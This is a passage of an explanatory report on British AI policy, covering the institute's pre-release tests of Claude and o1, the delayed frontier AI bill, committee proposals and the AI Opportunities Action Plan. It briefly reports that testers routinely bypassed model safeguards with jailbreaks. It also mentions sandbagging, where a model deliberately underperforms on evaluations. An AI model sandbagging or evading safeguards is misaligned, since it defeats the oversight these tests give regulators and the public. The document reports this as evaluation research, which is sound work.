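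The institute has only a short time with each model, so it has to start preparing before the model arrives. It writes down its methods, its comparison models and a draft of the report, and has senior researchers and outside advisers review them. This practice, which scientists call preregistration, saves time and makes it harder to pick a flattering or alarming way of presenting the results afterwards.

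The British institute's cyber test had 47 flag challenges. Fifteen came from a public student competition, and the institute's staff and outside experts wrote the other 32. Expert reviewers rated the difficulty of each on a scale from no skill to the abilities of a well-resourced state. Most were rated near the bottom, at the level of a technically minded person with no security training or an "apprentice" with one to three years in the job. A few needed more experience, but none tested the skills of a state. The institute had listed nine kinds of cyber skill, but the test did not cover three of them, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access).

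The staff first ran the model on a separate set of practice tasks and read through the results for faults in the test itself, such as a badly worded prompt or a broken tool. They fixed these before running the full set. Separate practice tasks matter because a team that tunes its prompts on the real test tasks will overestimate the model. Some faults appeared only in the full run. The model sometimes found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format, and staff later counted those answers as correct.

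The model had ten attempts at each task and passed if it succeeded once. This scoring suits the threat, since an attacker who can see whether a break-in has worked can keep trying. It also makes a weak model look stronger. If the attempts were independent, a model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each would pass about 65 per cent of the time.

Staff then examined some of the failures by giving the model hints or correcting it as it worked. On one hard task, which involved three weaknesses in a system, the model consistently found two but showed no sign that it could exploit the third, even with hints. On another, which involved redirecting people to a false internet address, it found the devices on the network and made a correct plan but could not carry it out. Both tasks would count as failures in a simple score, but the closer examination suggested that the model could already help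 a person who knew how to do the rest.

The institutes compared the model's scores with those of others already on the market. Claude solved 90 per cent of the 29 challenges at the lowest level, against 82 per cent for its predecessor and 52 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. At apprentice level it solved 36 per cent, against 29 per cent for its predecessor and none for GPT-4o. That level had only 14 tasks, of which Claude solved five and the earlier version four. The institutes expressed their uncertainty as a standard error, the spread of the scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Here it is about 13 percentage points, nearly twice the gap between the two Claude versions.

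Comparisons with people were less consistent. The American institute used a public set of biology questions that experts with doctorates had also answered. The model did significantly worse than the experts on most kinds of question, but with specialist software it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. For the British cyber tasks, "apprentice level" was a reviewer's estimate of who could solve a task, and the institutes did not guarantee that the tasks resembled an apprentice's real work.

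Both institutes also attacked the safeguards. US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the American testers got round the built-in safeguards in most cases with publicly known jailbreaks. The British testers routinely got round them using public methods and some of their own. Earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models.

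The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release. The public saw a version on 19 November, four weeks after it. The British institute withheld all its results on biology and gave no detailed reason. It had said in February that it would publish only a selection of results and would hold back sensitive, commercial or national security information. Withholding the biology results is defensible, because a detailed account of where a model helps with dangerous biology could help someone trying to cause harm. But the public therefore cannot check the institute's work in one of the areas that worried it most.

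### The test of o1

A joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December and showed how much such tests depend on which version the testers receive. OpenAI supplied an early version without all the protections planned for release. According to the second report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), this version had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the staff adapted their scaffold, ran the tests, found remaining faults, and ran the full set again. The staff made no claims about the performance of any other version. Unlike the Claude report, this one had no section on safeguards.

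The two institutes also got different results on cyber skills, where o1 beat the other models only in the American tests. On 40 public challenges, the American institute found that o1 solved 45 per cent within ten attempts, against 35 per cent for the best of the other models it tried. On the British tasks, o1 matched the best rival at apprentice level, at 46 per cent, and trailed it on the easier ones, at 79 per cent against 90.

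Experts from the National Security Agency and the American government's cybersecurity agency read transcripts of the model's attempts and advised on how realistic the tasks were. The American institute can therefore draw on more than its small budget pays for, although the British institute also has close links to an intelligence agency, GCHQ.

### The terms of access

The institute gets models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers, The Indian Express reported in October 2026. It cannot insist on seeing a model or stop a release. In its February 2024 statement, it described itself as "not a regulator" and a "secondary check", and said it was not responsible for what companies did with its findings. If it found something alarming, it could tell the company and warn ministers, who also had no general power to block the model.

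A company can also comply while giving testers too little access for a good test. In October 2024 the institute said it needed both the version meant for the public and a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testing the helpful-only version shows what the model can do once somebody gets past its safeguards, and comparing the two versions shows how much the safeguards achieve. The institute also wanted to be able to turn other protections on and off, train the model further, and talk to the company's own testers before and during the work.

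The other constraint is time, because companies often finish a model shortly before releasing it. The institute complained mildly that deadlines made it hard to check its own work. It was considering testing mostly on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the final one, but did not yet know how to define "similar". The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied illustrates this difficulty.

Developers and the institute both have secrets to protect. Developers do not want rivals to learn about unreleased products, so the institute restricts each project to a named list of staff and gives codenames to the company and the test. The institute does not want developers to learn its questions, so it asks them to guarantee that they will not record its prompts. This leads to an awkward negotiation over how much to reveal. A developer needs detail to fix a weakness or challenge a finding, but the more it knows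 about the test, the more easily it can build a model that passes.

A minister told the House of Lords, in a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, that developers gave the institute early access because they respected it. This is partly true, since the institute finds faults that companies want to fix. Beaumont said its work with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of weaknesses in their protections against biological misuse. A company can also point to an outside test as evidence of good behaviour. But these reasons are weaker when testing is inconvenient, as it would be for a company about to lose a commercial race. Respect also did not prevent the interruption of access in the autumn of 2026.

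### Did the companies keep their promises?

The arrangement's weakness led to a public dispute within six months of Bletchley. In April 2024, Politico reported that most leading laboratories had still not let the institute test a model before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Critics saw this as evidence that the companies had broken their word to Sunak.

The institute had given a more positive account in February, when it announced that it had begun testing models before release. Both accounts could be true, because one company's cooperation would have been enough to begin. The institute also admitted in February that it lacked the capacity to test every model released, so the companies were not necessarily to blame for every missing test. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's dated list of its publications, lists a first technical report on leading models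 in May.

It is hard to tell whether anyone broke a promise, because the companies had not agreed at Bletchley how many models to provide, how early, or for how long. By October 2024 the institute said it had carried out several tests before release, and the reports on Claude and o1 show that Anthropic and OpenAI both took part that autumn. The critics' complaint therefore fits the first few months better than the whole year. But a company could delay for months without legal penalty, and Parliament could not easily find out which ones had done so.

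### Can a test show that a model is safe?

In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* criticised the British approach for not properly assuring that AI systems are safe. It called for more testing with each sector's regulators in the settings where people use the systems, and for legal powers in place of voluntary access.

The institute agreed with its critics that its tests could not certify a model as safe. It had written in February that the tests were not comprehensive and did not aim to designate any system "safe". In October it judged the science too immature for independent tests to serve as certification. The reports on Claude and o1 both carried a warning not to treat the results as a sign that a model was fit for release. The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, had set a more modest goal of minimising surprise from rapid advances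 in AI.

This modesty is justified, since a model that fails a test might still succeed with a better prompt, better tools or more computing power. In both 2024 reports the institutes acknowledged that they had spent much less on the models than hiring a person for the same work would have cost, and that users would probably find better methods after release. The institute's later research, including its 2026 work on how higher computing limits change the results, gave further reasons to treat a failure with caution. A model might also perform badly on purpose, which is known as "sandbagging". In 2025 the institute evaluated ten ways of detecting this.

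A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and it is one way to get from test results to a judgement about safety. The institute began working on safety cases in August 2024. The simplest kind is an argument that a model is too weak to do the harm in question, and the institute published a template for one about cyber attacks that November. Such an argument works only while models stay weak. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to show that its safeguards will hold, and the institute had just reported that it could routinely get round the safeguards on Claude.

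The Ada Lovelace Institute's case for testing in context is strong for everyday harms. A test of whether a model knows microbiology does not show whether a benefits office can safely use it to advise claimants. The AI Security Institute did some work of this kind in its first months. One model recommended a career in diplomacy to a teenager interested in French and history 93 per cent of the time when the parents were affluent, but 13 per cent of the time when they were less affluent. A regulator that knew how schools gave careers advice could have made more use of this result. Testing the model itself makes more sense for deliberate misuse, which is not confined to one sector.

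Legal powers could secure earlier access, better versions of models and more time, all of which would improve the institute's tests. But a failed attack would still not prove that a model was safe. A power to block a release would need an agreed threshold of danger and a test that could reliably show when a model had crossed it, and in October 2024 the institute was still working towards both. That is a reason to draft such a power carefully, but a weak reason to let companies refuse testing altogether.

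The public has come to expect more of the institute than it claims to do. In a 2026 Commons debate reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's work before release had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. The institute could not have stopped xAI from releasing Grok, whatever its tests had found.

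## The promised law on frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

Long before the complaints about Grok, both main parties had accepted that voluntary access might not be enough. In February 2024, Sunak's government wrote in its response to comments on its white paper that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, once governments understood the risks better. It thought Britain might need binding duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but it set no date for them and kept the voluntary scheme.

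Labour went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, promising binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models. Labour won, and Keir Starmer became prime minister. In the King's Speech that month, the government was more cautious, saying it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to "place requirements on" these developers, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, an opinion piece from March 2026. Ministers listed no AI bill for the session.

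### What the bill would have changed

Before the institute changed its name in February 2025, ministers gave more detail in a reply to a Commons committee. They agreed that AI needed its own legislation. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, they promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and to put the institute on a statutory footing. *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, reports that the original bill would have required companies to submit their models to the institute for testing.

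Compulsory testing would have made it unlawful for a company to refuse tests, but ministers never published the details that would have determined how much this improved on voluntary access. If the duty were loosely worded, a company could satisfy it by handing over an unfinished version of its model a few days before release. The law would also have needed a separate clause to give anyone the power to stop a release after a bad result.

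Putting the institute on a statutory footing would have changed less from day to day. An Act could have made it safer from ministers by leaving any decision to merge, redirect or close it to Parliament. It could also have given the institute fixed duties, such as telling MPs which companies had cooperated. But without compulsory testing, the institute would still have depended on companies to let it examine their models. The government said the change aimed to strengthen the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers, which suggests that ministers did not intend to turn it into a regulator.

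### How the bill slipped

The draft bill expected at the end of 2024 did not appear. Mediafax reported that by June 2025 Technology Secretary Peter Kyle was planning a comprehensive bill for the next parliamentary session instead of the narrow one, and wanted it to cover copyright too. Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush were among the artists opposing a proposal to let developers train models on protected work unless its owner opted out. Peers had voted to make AI companies disclose whether they used such material. The government would not give way, but Kyle promised economic and technical assessments and a cross-party group of parliamentarians to work on the dispute.

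Kyle himself said he wanted a wider bill. Mediafax also reported that the government had delayed the narrow bill to align itself with Donald Trump's administration and avoid discouraging investment, but named no minister or official as its source. In *AI Report Card Update!*, written for the law firm Lewis Silkin, Davé (2026) likewise suspected a "Washington effect", in which American caution about regulation made other governments less willing to act. Davé also noted that the 50 commitments the government made in January 2025 to promote growth through AI did not include stronger AI legislation.

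Relations with Washington are a plausible reason for the delay, since Britain needed American companies both for the models it tested and for much of the investment it wanted. But they probably do not explain all of it, because ministers missed the first date between Trump's election and his inauguration.

Copyright was a poor reason to delay a testing law. A duty to submit a model for testing does not depend on who owns the training data, so Parliament could have passed it while the argument over music and books continued. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a joint paper with people from industry, universities and civil society, had advised that the first bill need not cover everything. Kyle's approach had some justification, because parliamentary time is scarce and a government that has legislated on AI once may not do so again for years. But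 it tied a measure affecting a few companies to one of the most bitter disputes in British technology policy, and it made sense only if the wider bill came soon.

Ministers promised a consultation in the autumn of 2025 but had not published it by March 2026. By then, according to Computer Weekly, the government had indicated that it needed new legislation for frontier AI, copyright, AI chatbots and the AI Growth Lab, a planned scheme for testing products that existing rules hold back. The magazine's columnist expected the King's Speech that spring to contain no specific AI bill. The government introduced no bill on frontier models in the parliamentary session that followed.

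Members of either House can introduce private members' bills, but these seldom become law without ministers' support. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced one in November 2023 to create an AI authority. Peers debated an AI regulation bill again on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister replying cited Britain's work with the United Nations, the Council of Europe and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and called the AI Security Institute "world-leading".

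### A new prime minister and no bill

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and promoted Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at DSIT, to be minister for AI with a seat at Cabinet meetings. The government's AI policy update of 7 September still listed no legislation on frontier models.

In August Narayan told Reuters that ministers would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He added that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. That was a fair argument for patience, but he did not say how ministers would know that the arrangements had failed. The institute's loss of early access that autumn is a weaker argument for a British law than it seems, because the White House reportedly applied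 the pressure, and an Act of Parliament could not have overruled it.

At the Labour Party conference Narayan argued instead that Britain had in effect already banned "superintelligence", a hypothetical AI that could surpass or outmanoeuvre human control. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quoted John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed work can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim by the owner rather than a ban.

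Another lawyer, Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing, cited the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain. The case points to a larger problem with Narayan's argument. The bill promised in 2024 mainly concerned models that American companies train abroad and offer to British users, and restrictions on training in Britain do nothing to make those models safer.

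Narayan sounded more willing on 12 October, when he said in a speech at Imperial College London, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He proposed changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords, including ways to report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that he had offered no new regulatory power or timetable and had put no obligation on developers. She added that even the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services that suffered an attack.

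### What the committees proposed

On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a much broader law than Labour had promised. Its inquiry had taken more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) objected that powerful developers could pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find a fault or prevent harm. The committee was concerned with harms such as deepfake sexual images, unjustified disciplinary action against workers, and the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities.

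The committee wanted one law for every sector, with heavier duties for riskier systems, and one new body to enforce it, which would be able to test systems before they reached the market and withdraw dangerous ones. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee also wanted to prohibit some uses, such as subliminal techniques, along with the development of very powerful systems such as superintelligence. Public consultation would settle the details. The committee also recommended giving the AI Security Institute a statutory basis.

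Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, introduced a private member's bill the same month to ban superintelligence. The non-profit ControlAI drafted it. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, the bill defines superintelligence by its effect, as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or circumvent the human authorities responsible. It would also monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could contribute to such a system. The definition identifies the danger well, but a developer could hardly know in advance whether a planned system would meet it, so in practice the ban would depend mostly on controlling precursors. The Commons listed the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave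 the bill little chance without government backing.

On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a law closer to the one in Labour's manifesto, but with far stronger powers. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), noted that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that a company would report an incident, or act when the institute judged a risk more serious than the company did.

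The committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator would be able to demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a release. Developers would have to report incidents and near misses. Former employees had told MPs about contracts and financial penalties that discouraged staff from raising concerns, so the committee wanted legal protection for whistleblowers.

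Keeping the regulator separate from the institute helps because companies are more likely to discuss weaknesses openly with researchers who cannot fine them. But a regulator without technical staff would rely on the institute to tell it when to act, and companies would soon notice. The separation might therefore protect the institute's working relationships less than the committee hoped.

The government was due to reply to the Joint Committee by 14 November but missed the deadline. Its eventual reply contained no commitment to a dedicated bill, an oversight body or a statutory institute, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Ministers said they would keep the law under review. Ministers from the same party had promised a statutory institute about two years earlier.

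### Whether existing law is enough

Existing regulators gave the best evidence against a single AI regulator. In February 2026 three of them told the Joint Committee that equality law already covered much of the discrimination AI might cause, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The Information Commissioner's Office also thought the challenges AI posed for privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". At least 13 regulators had some responsibility for AI, and the witnesses preferred a body to coordinate them. The three regulators were short of money and staff. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget had stood at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair said was equivalent to a 35 per cent cut.

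A witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that existing duties apply equally to AI and to much older statistical methods. *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026), an article from the law firm Brabners, adds that a single body might lack the specialist knowledge to oversee both hospitals and legal services.

These are good objections to the Joint Committee's bill, but they barely apply to the narrow bill Labour promised. The three regulators also said they had no power to approve or refuse a new AI product. More money would help the equality commission investigate a biased hiring tool, but it would not require OpenAI to give anyone an unreleased model.

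Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer on the Joint Committee, compared AI to medicines, which have their own regulator even though they also raise questions of privacy and human rights. The comparison supports checks before release, but it is imperfect because a drug company seeks approval to treat a particular condition and can run a trial for it, whereas nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model.

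### Costs, reach and timing

Opponents of new rules also worry about growth. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, an American cybersecurity company, warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness" in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. But Erin Young of the Institute of Directors, which represents business leaders, argued that effective governance helps companies choose a direction. The business committee also thought that protections would give small firms the confidence to adopt AI. The concern about growth is a persuasive argument against rules for every firm that uses AI, but a much weaker one against a testing duty for a few very large developers.

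Some developers want legislation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published proposed principles for it in November 2026, including risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. This weakens the claim that any binding rule would drive the industry away. But a large company can gain from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford, so its support does not show that the rules are well designed.

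The more difficult problem is that American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction, as the business committee acknowledged. Britain could still set conditions for offering a model to British customers. A company might comply, or it might delay the British release, which would hurt the government's plans for adoption. The case for acting alone depends heavily on how companies would respond, which ministers have not tested. Some of the leading models are also open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and they would remain in circulation whatever the company decided.

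Waiting also has drawbacks. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, warned that "wait and see" would turn into "whack-a-mole", with ministers responding to one problem after another. Sobel similarly argued in TRT Haber's Turkish news report *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* that waiting in such a fast-moving sector means noticing the growing risks too late. An Ofcom director told the Joint Committee that regulation could not keep pace with AI. That is a strong argument against writing technical limits into an Act, because they might be out of date within months, but a weaker one against a general power to demand access, which would also apply to future models.

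### What the public says

A survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 88 per cent of people in Britain thought the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed serious risks, Mediafax reported in 2025. Most also thought that private companies should not be solely responsible for AI safety.

The majority was so large partly because the question was about a product already known to be dangerous, and few people would want the government to be powerless to stop one. Respondents were not asked whether they would accept a later release, a higher price or a new regulator. The result is therefore better evidence of support for a power to stop harmful products than for any of the bills before Parliament. Still, the narrow bill that ministers had postponed was reportedly about testing, so the public wanted something stronger than that.

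### The rules elsewhere

The European Union's AI Act already sets binding rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. The Commission can demand access to a model for evaluation and require a company to restrict or withdraw it, but developers do not need the Commission's approval before release.

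California's law, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, and they may not punish whistleblowers. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither state gives officials a general right to test a model before release.

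British officials can read what companies publish under these laws, and British users may benefit from precautions taken to comply with them. Similar British rules would add less to the largest developers' burden, because they already have to prepare much of the paperwork. This overlap also means that copying California's law would do little to help the institute. A law would help the institute most if it guaranteed early access to models and gave somebody the power to act on the test results.

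## The AI Opportunities Action Plan and the company agreements, 2025 to 2026

While the promised law on frontier models was delayed, ministers moved quickly on growth. Soon after the 2024 election, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, asked Matt Clifford to write a plan to build up British AI and spread its use. Clifford had helped the previous Conservative government organise the Bletchley AI safety summit. His *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the UK government published on 13 January, made 50 recommendations. According to *Unpacking the UK's AI Action Plan* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, ministers endorsed all of them and scheduled most of the immediate steps for the next 12 months.

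Clifford called the plan an "asymmetric bet". He argued that Britain would gain from using existing systems even if AI stopped improving. If it kept improving, a country with no stake in the technology would have to accept decisions made elsewhere. The argument's weakness is that a data centre pays off only if it has electricity and customers, and in 2026 some British projects had trouble finding either.

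### What Clifford asked for

The plan's most precise target was to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded computers for researchers and start-ups, to at least twenty times its capacity by 2030. Clifford expected each pound spent on chips to buy eight times as much computing by then, so the government could reach the target for about two and a half times the cost of the existing capacity if it bought everything at 2030 prices.

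The planned twentyfold increase in public computing power is small by the standards of frontier AI. By Clifford's own figures, the computing power used to train frontier models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 and would probably grow at a similar rate until 2029. The planned public computers could help a university train a scientific model, but they would not enable a British laboratory to keep up with OpenAI.

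Clifford expected private firms to provide most of the computing based in Britain. To attract them, he proposed AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres would get faster planning approval and help with power supply. He suggested former industrial towns and coastal Scotland, which had spare energy capacity, and named the Culham Science Centre, home of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as a possible pilot site.

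For public services, Clifford wanted officials to keep track of what AI could do, run small trials quickly and spread the ones that worked. He proposed checking cheap pilots lightly, increasing scrutiny as spending rose, and paying the state's AI specialists at least 75 per cent of the private-sector rate. He put the possible gain from adoption across the economy at £400 billion by 2030 and claimed that AI assistants could free up to 20 per cent of an employee's time. Neither figure is strong evidence for a national programme, because the first came from a report by the consultancy Public First on Google's impact in Britain and the second from interviews with business leaders.

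His last recommendation was a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, which would invest in companies, form joint ventures and offer firms sites, computing power and public data. In exchange, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over the governance of frontier AI. As a shareholder, the government could press developers for things it had no legal power to require, but only if the unit had enough money to matter to them.

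### Regulators, assurance and the institute

Clifford praised Britain's "pro-innovation" approach to regulation and asked ministers to preserve it. Regulators already had a duty to consider economic growth, and he wanted each to report every year on how it had helped AI-driven innovation, with figures such as the time it took to decide on licences. If that failed, he suggested that a central body could license trials of products that sector rules would otherwise block, and take on the liability. The 2023 white paper had rejected a new AI regulator for fear of confusion with the existing ones, but Clifford was willing to risk some for a body that promoted innovation.

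Clifford described the institute's success as "a significant and growing source of international influence for the UK" and recommended that the government keep funding and expanding it. He also urged ministers to clarify quickly how they would regulate frontier models, and wrote that a top priority for any such rules should be preserving the "capability, trust and collaboration" that the institute had built up. He had good reason to protect the relationships that gave Britain access to unreleased models, but ministers who put developers' cooperation first are unlikely to write many rules that developers would resist.

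The plan also called for more AI assurance, which means checking that a system works as its maker claims. The institute mostly studies what a frontier model could do in the wrong hands, whereas an assurance firm might check whether a hospital's software is accurate. The government later published a Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap to develop a market for such checks, set up an £11 million fund for new methods, and created a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. This work is closer to the everyday harms that critics of Bletchley had raised. However, a firm has little reason to pay for an independent check that neither the law nor its customers require.

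### Thirty-eight out of fifty

In January 2026 ministers published a one-year report on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) and claimed to have met 38 of the 50 commitments. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) graded this "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus" and noted that ministers had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. Hersey (2026), in *In UK’s plan for AI-fueled growth, real progress on regulation is hard*, also found the least progress on regulation. Li, a business school professor, dismissed the anniversary as "a predictable flurry of reassurance" in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*.

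The score mainly measures what officials have done. Many of the recommendations are for the government to set something up, so officials can complete them before anyone benefits. Ministers acknowledged this when they listed taking the growth zones "from designation to delivery" among the work still to do.

The best evidence of adoption came from the NHS, where AI assisted with a third of chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. This was routine use, although the number of scans does not show how many patients got an earlier diagnosis. Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle as technology secretary, also wrote that the NHS was using AI to halve treatment times for stroke patients. Other tools were at an earlier stage. About 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities used Minute, which summarises meetings, and trials of AI tutors in schools had yet to begin. Companies working with the government had delivered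 more than a million short AI courses, towards a goal of training 10 million workers by 2030. The £400 billion forecast depends on higher productivity across the economy, but the UK government did not estimate how far any of this had raised it.

Public computing capacity grew tenfold between 2024 and 2025, from 2 to 21 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second), according to an infographic on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). Much of the attention went to Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that opened in Bristol in July 2025. The target for 2030 is 420 exaflops, twenty times the 2025 figure. Ministers planned to increase supercomputer capacity at Cambridge sixfold in the spring of 2026.

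The National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, gave some reason to doubt the timetable. It found that delays in replacing Archer2, an ageing national supercomputer for research, had left Britain behind other countries, according to Computer Weekly's *UK falls behind on supercomputing amid slow investment, NAO warns*. Archer2 was due to close 13 months before its successor could start.

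Clifford's sovereign unit began with small projects, such as £8 million for a drug-discovery dataset and free computing time for a Cambridge team modelling materials. Ministers scheduled its next phase, an investment fund of up to £500 million, for April 2026 and chose James Wise, a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton, as its chair. The fund could make a real difference to a young company, but it is small compared with what even infrastructure firms raise. Nscale, a British builder of AI data centres, announced a single funding round of $2 billion in March 2026. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, said that month that Britain should back selected strengths to gain "strategic leverage" rather than copy every part of the industry, though its budget left it little alternative.

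### The data centres

By January 2026 the government had designated five growth zones, in Oxfordshire, the North East of England, Lanarkshire, North Wales and South Wales. It credited them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs, and offered cheaper energy to the zones in Scotland and the North East. It also counted £68 billion of AI investment pledged across the country since the plan came out.

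Most of these figures are for money that companies might spend. Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, sent a freedom of information request about the £20 billion that ministers had said the North East zone could attract. DSIT replied that this was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, according to *Zoned by the Applicants*, a blog post by europeanpowell, who advised on the group's research. Ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before ministers announced the zone, and no others were planned. If the official total for the five zones includes the £20 billion, this estimate makes up most of the total.

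After reports in the Guardian questioned whether the money was real, Narayan defended the numbers in City AM's *AI minister defends billions amid ‘phantom funding’ scrutiny*. He said the numbers described a pipeline of projects at different stages, and that "no one is saying" £68 billion of data centres was already operating. That is a reasonable way to describe construction, which takes years, but it means the public cannot judge the programme until the government separates signed contracts from projects it only hopes for.

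In September 2025 OpenAI, Nscale and the chipmaker Nvidia announced Stargate UK, a group of sites that included Cobalt Park in the North East zone. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026. In a statement reported in City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*, the company said it would proceed "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment.

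OpenAI had originally agreed only to "explore" using up to 8,000 Nvidia chips, and possibly 31,000 later, and nobody had applied for planning permission to expand Cobalt Park, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK*. Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, thought the concerns about energy and copyright were real but suspected that OpenAI was also limiting its risks before selling shares to the public. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called it "laughable" to blame regulation, given similar copyright disputes and the stricter rules elsewhere in Europe. Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project* reports that OpenAI had also decided not to expand its main Stargate site in Texas, which suggests that the causes were not only British.

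Microsoft's departure from another Nscale project in October 2026 pointed more clearly to a British problem. Collins (2026) reported in *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* that Microsoft had been the only publicly announced customer for a planned data centre in Essex, the country's largest. It left after learning that the site might not get enough grid power until the early to mid-2030s, according to *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026), Slashdot's summary of reporting by The Register.

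The grid was a known obstacle before Clifford wrote his plan. The National Audit Office's *Delays to electricity grid upgrades risk higher consumer bills* shows that, across projects of every kind, the share offered a connection when they wanted one fell from 64 per cent in 2019-20 to 16 per cent in 2023-24. In its autumn 2026 Budget, the government promised data centres faster connections. Koopman (2026) noted in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* that projects were also stuck in planning, the other delay that the growth zones were meant to shorten.

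### The agreements with the companies

In 2025 DSIT signed memoranda of understanding (written statements of shared intentions) with three frontier developers. Each covered both AI adoption and safety, and the parties described all three as voluntary and not legally binding.

Anthropic's agreement came first, in February 2025. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the company and DSIT agreed to explore how AI could help people find government information and services. Anthropic would also continue its research with the institute into the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The two sides planned to discuss supply chains, support for start-ups, and Anthropic's data on how people use its models at work. Anthropic later announced that DSIT had chosen it to help build an assistant for the government website GOV.UK,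 starting with advice for jobseekers. The company said the project built on the memorandum.

OpenAI's agreement in July focused more on growth. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agreed to look for uses of its models in government and business and to help find ways to deliver the infrastructure that Clifford wanted, possibly by taking part in growth zones. In the safety section, both sides agreed to improve their understanding of the risks and to reduce them, which "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. OpenAI did not promise in the document to provide a model before release. It was already a supplier, since officials used its GPT-4o model to sort replies to public consultations, according to the UK government.

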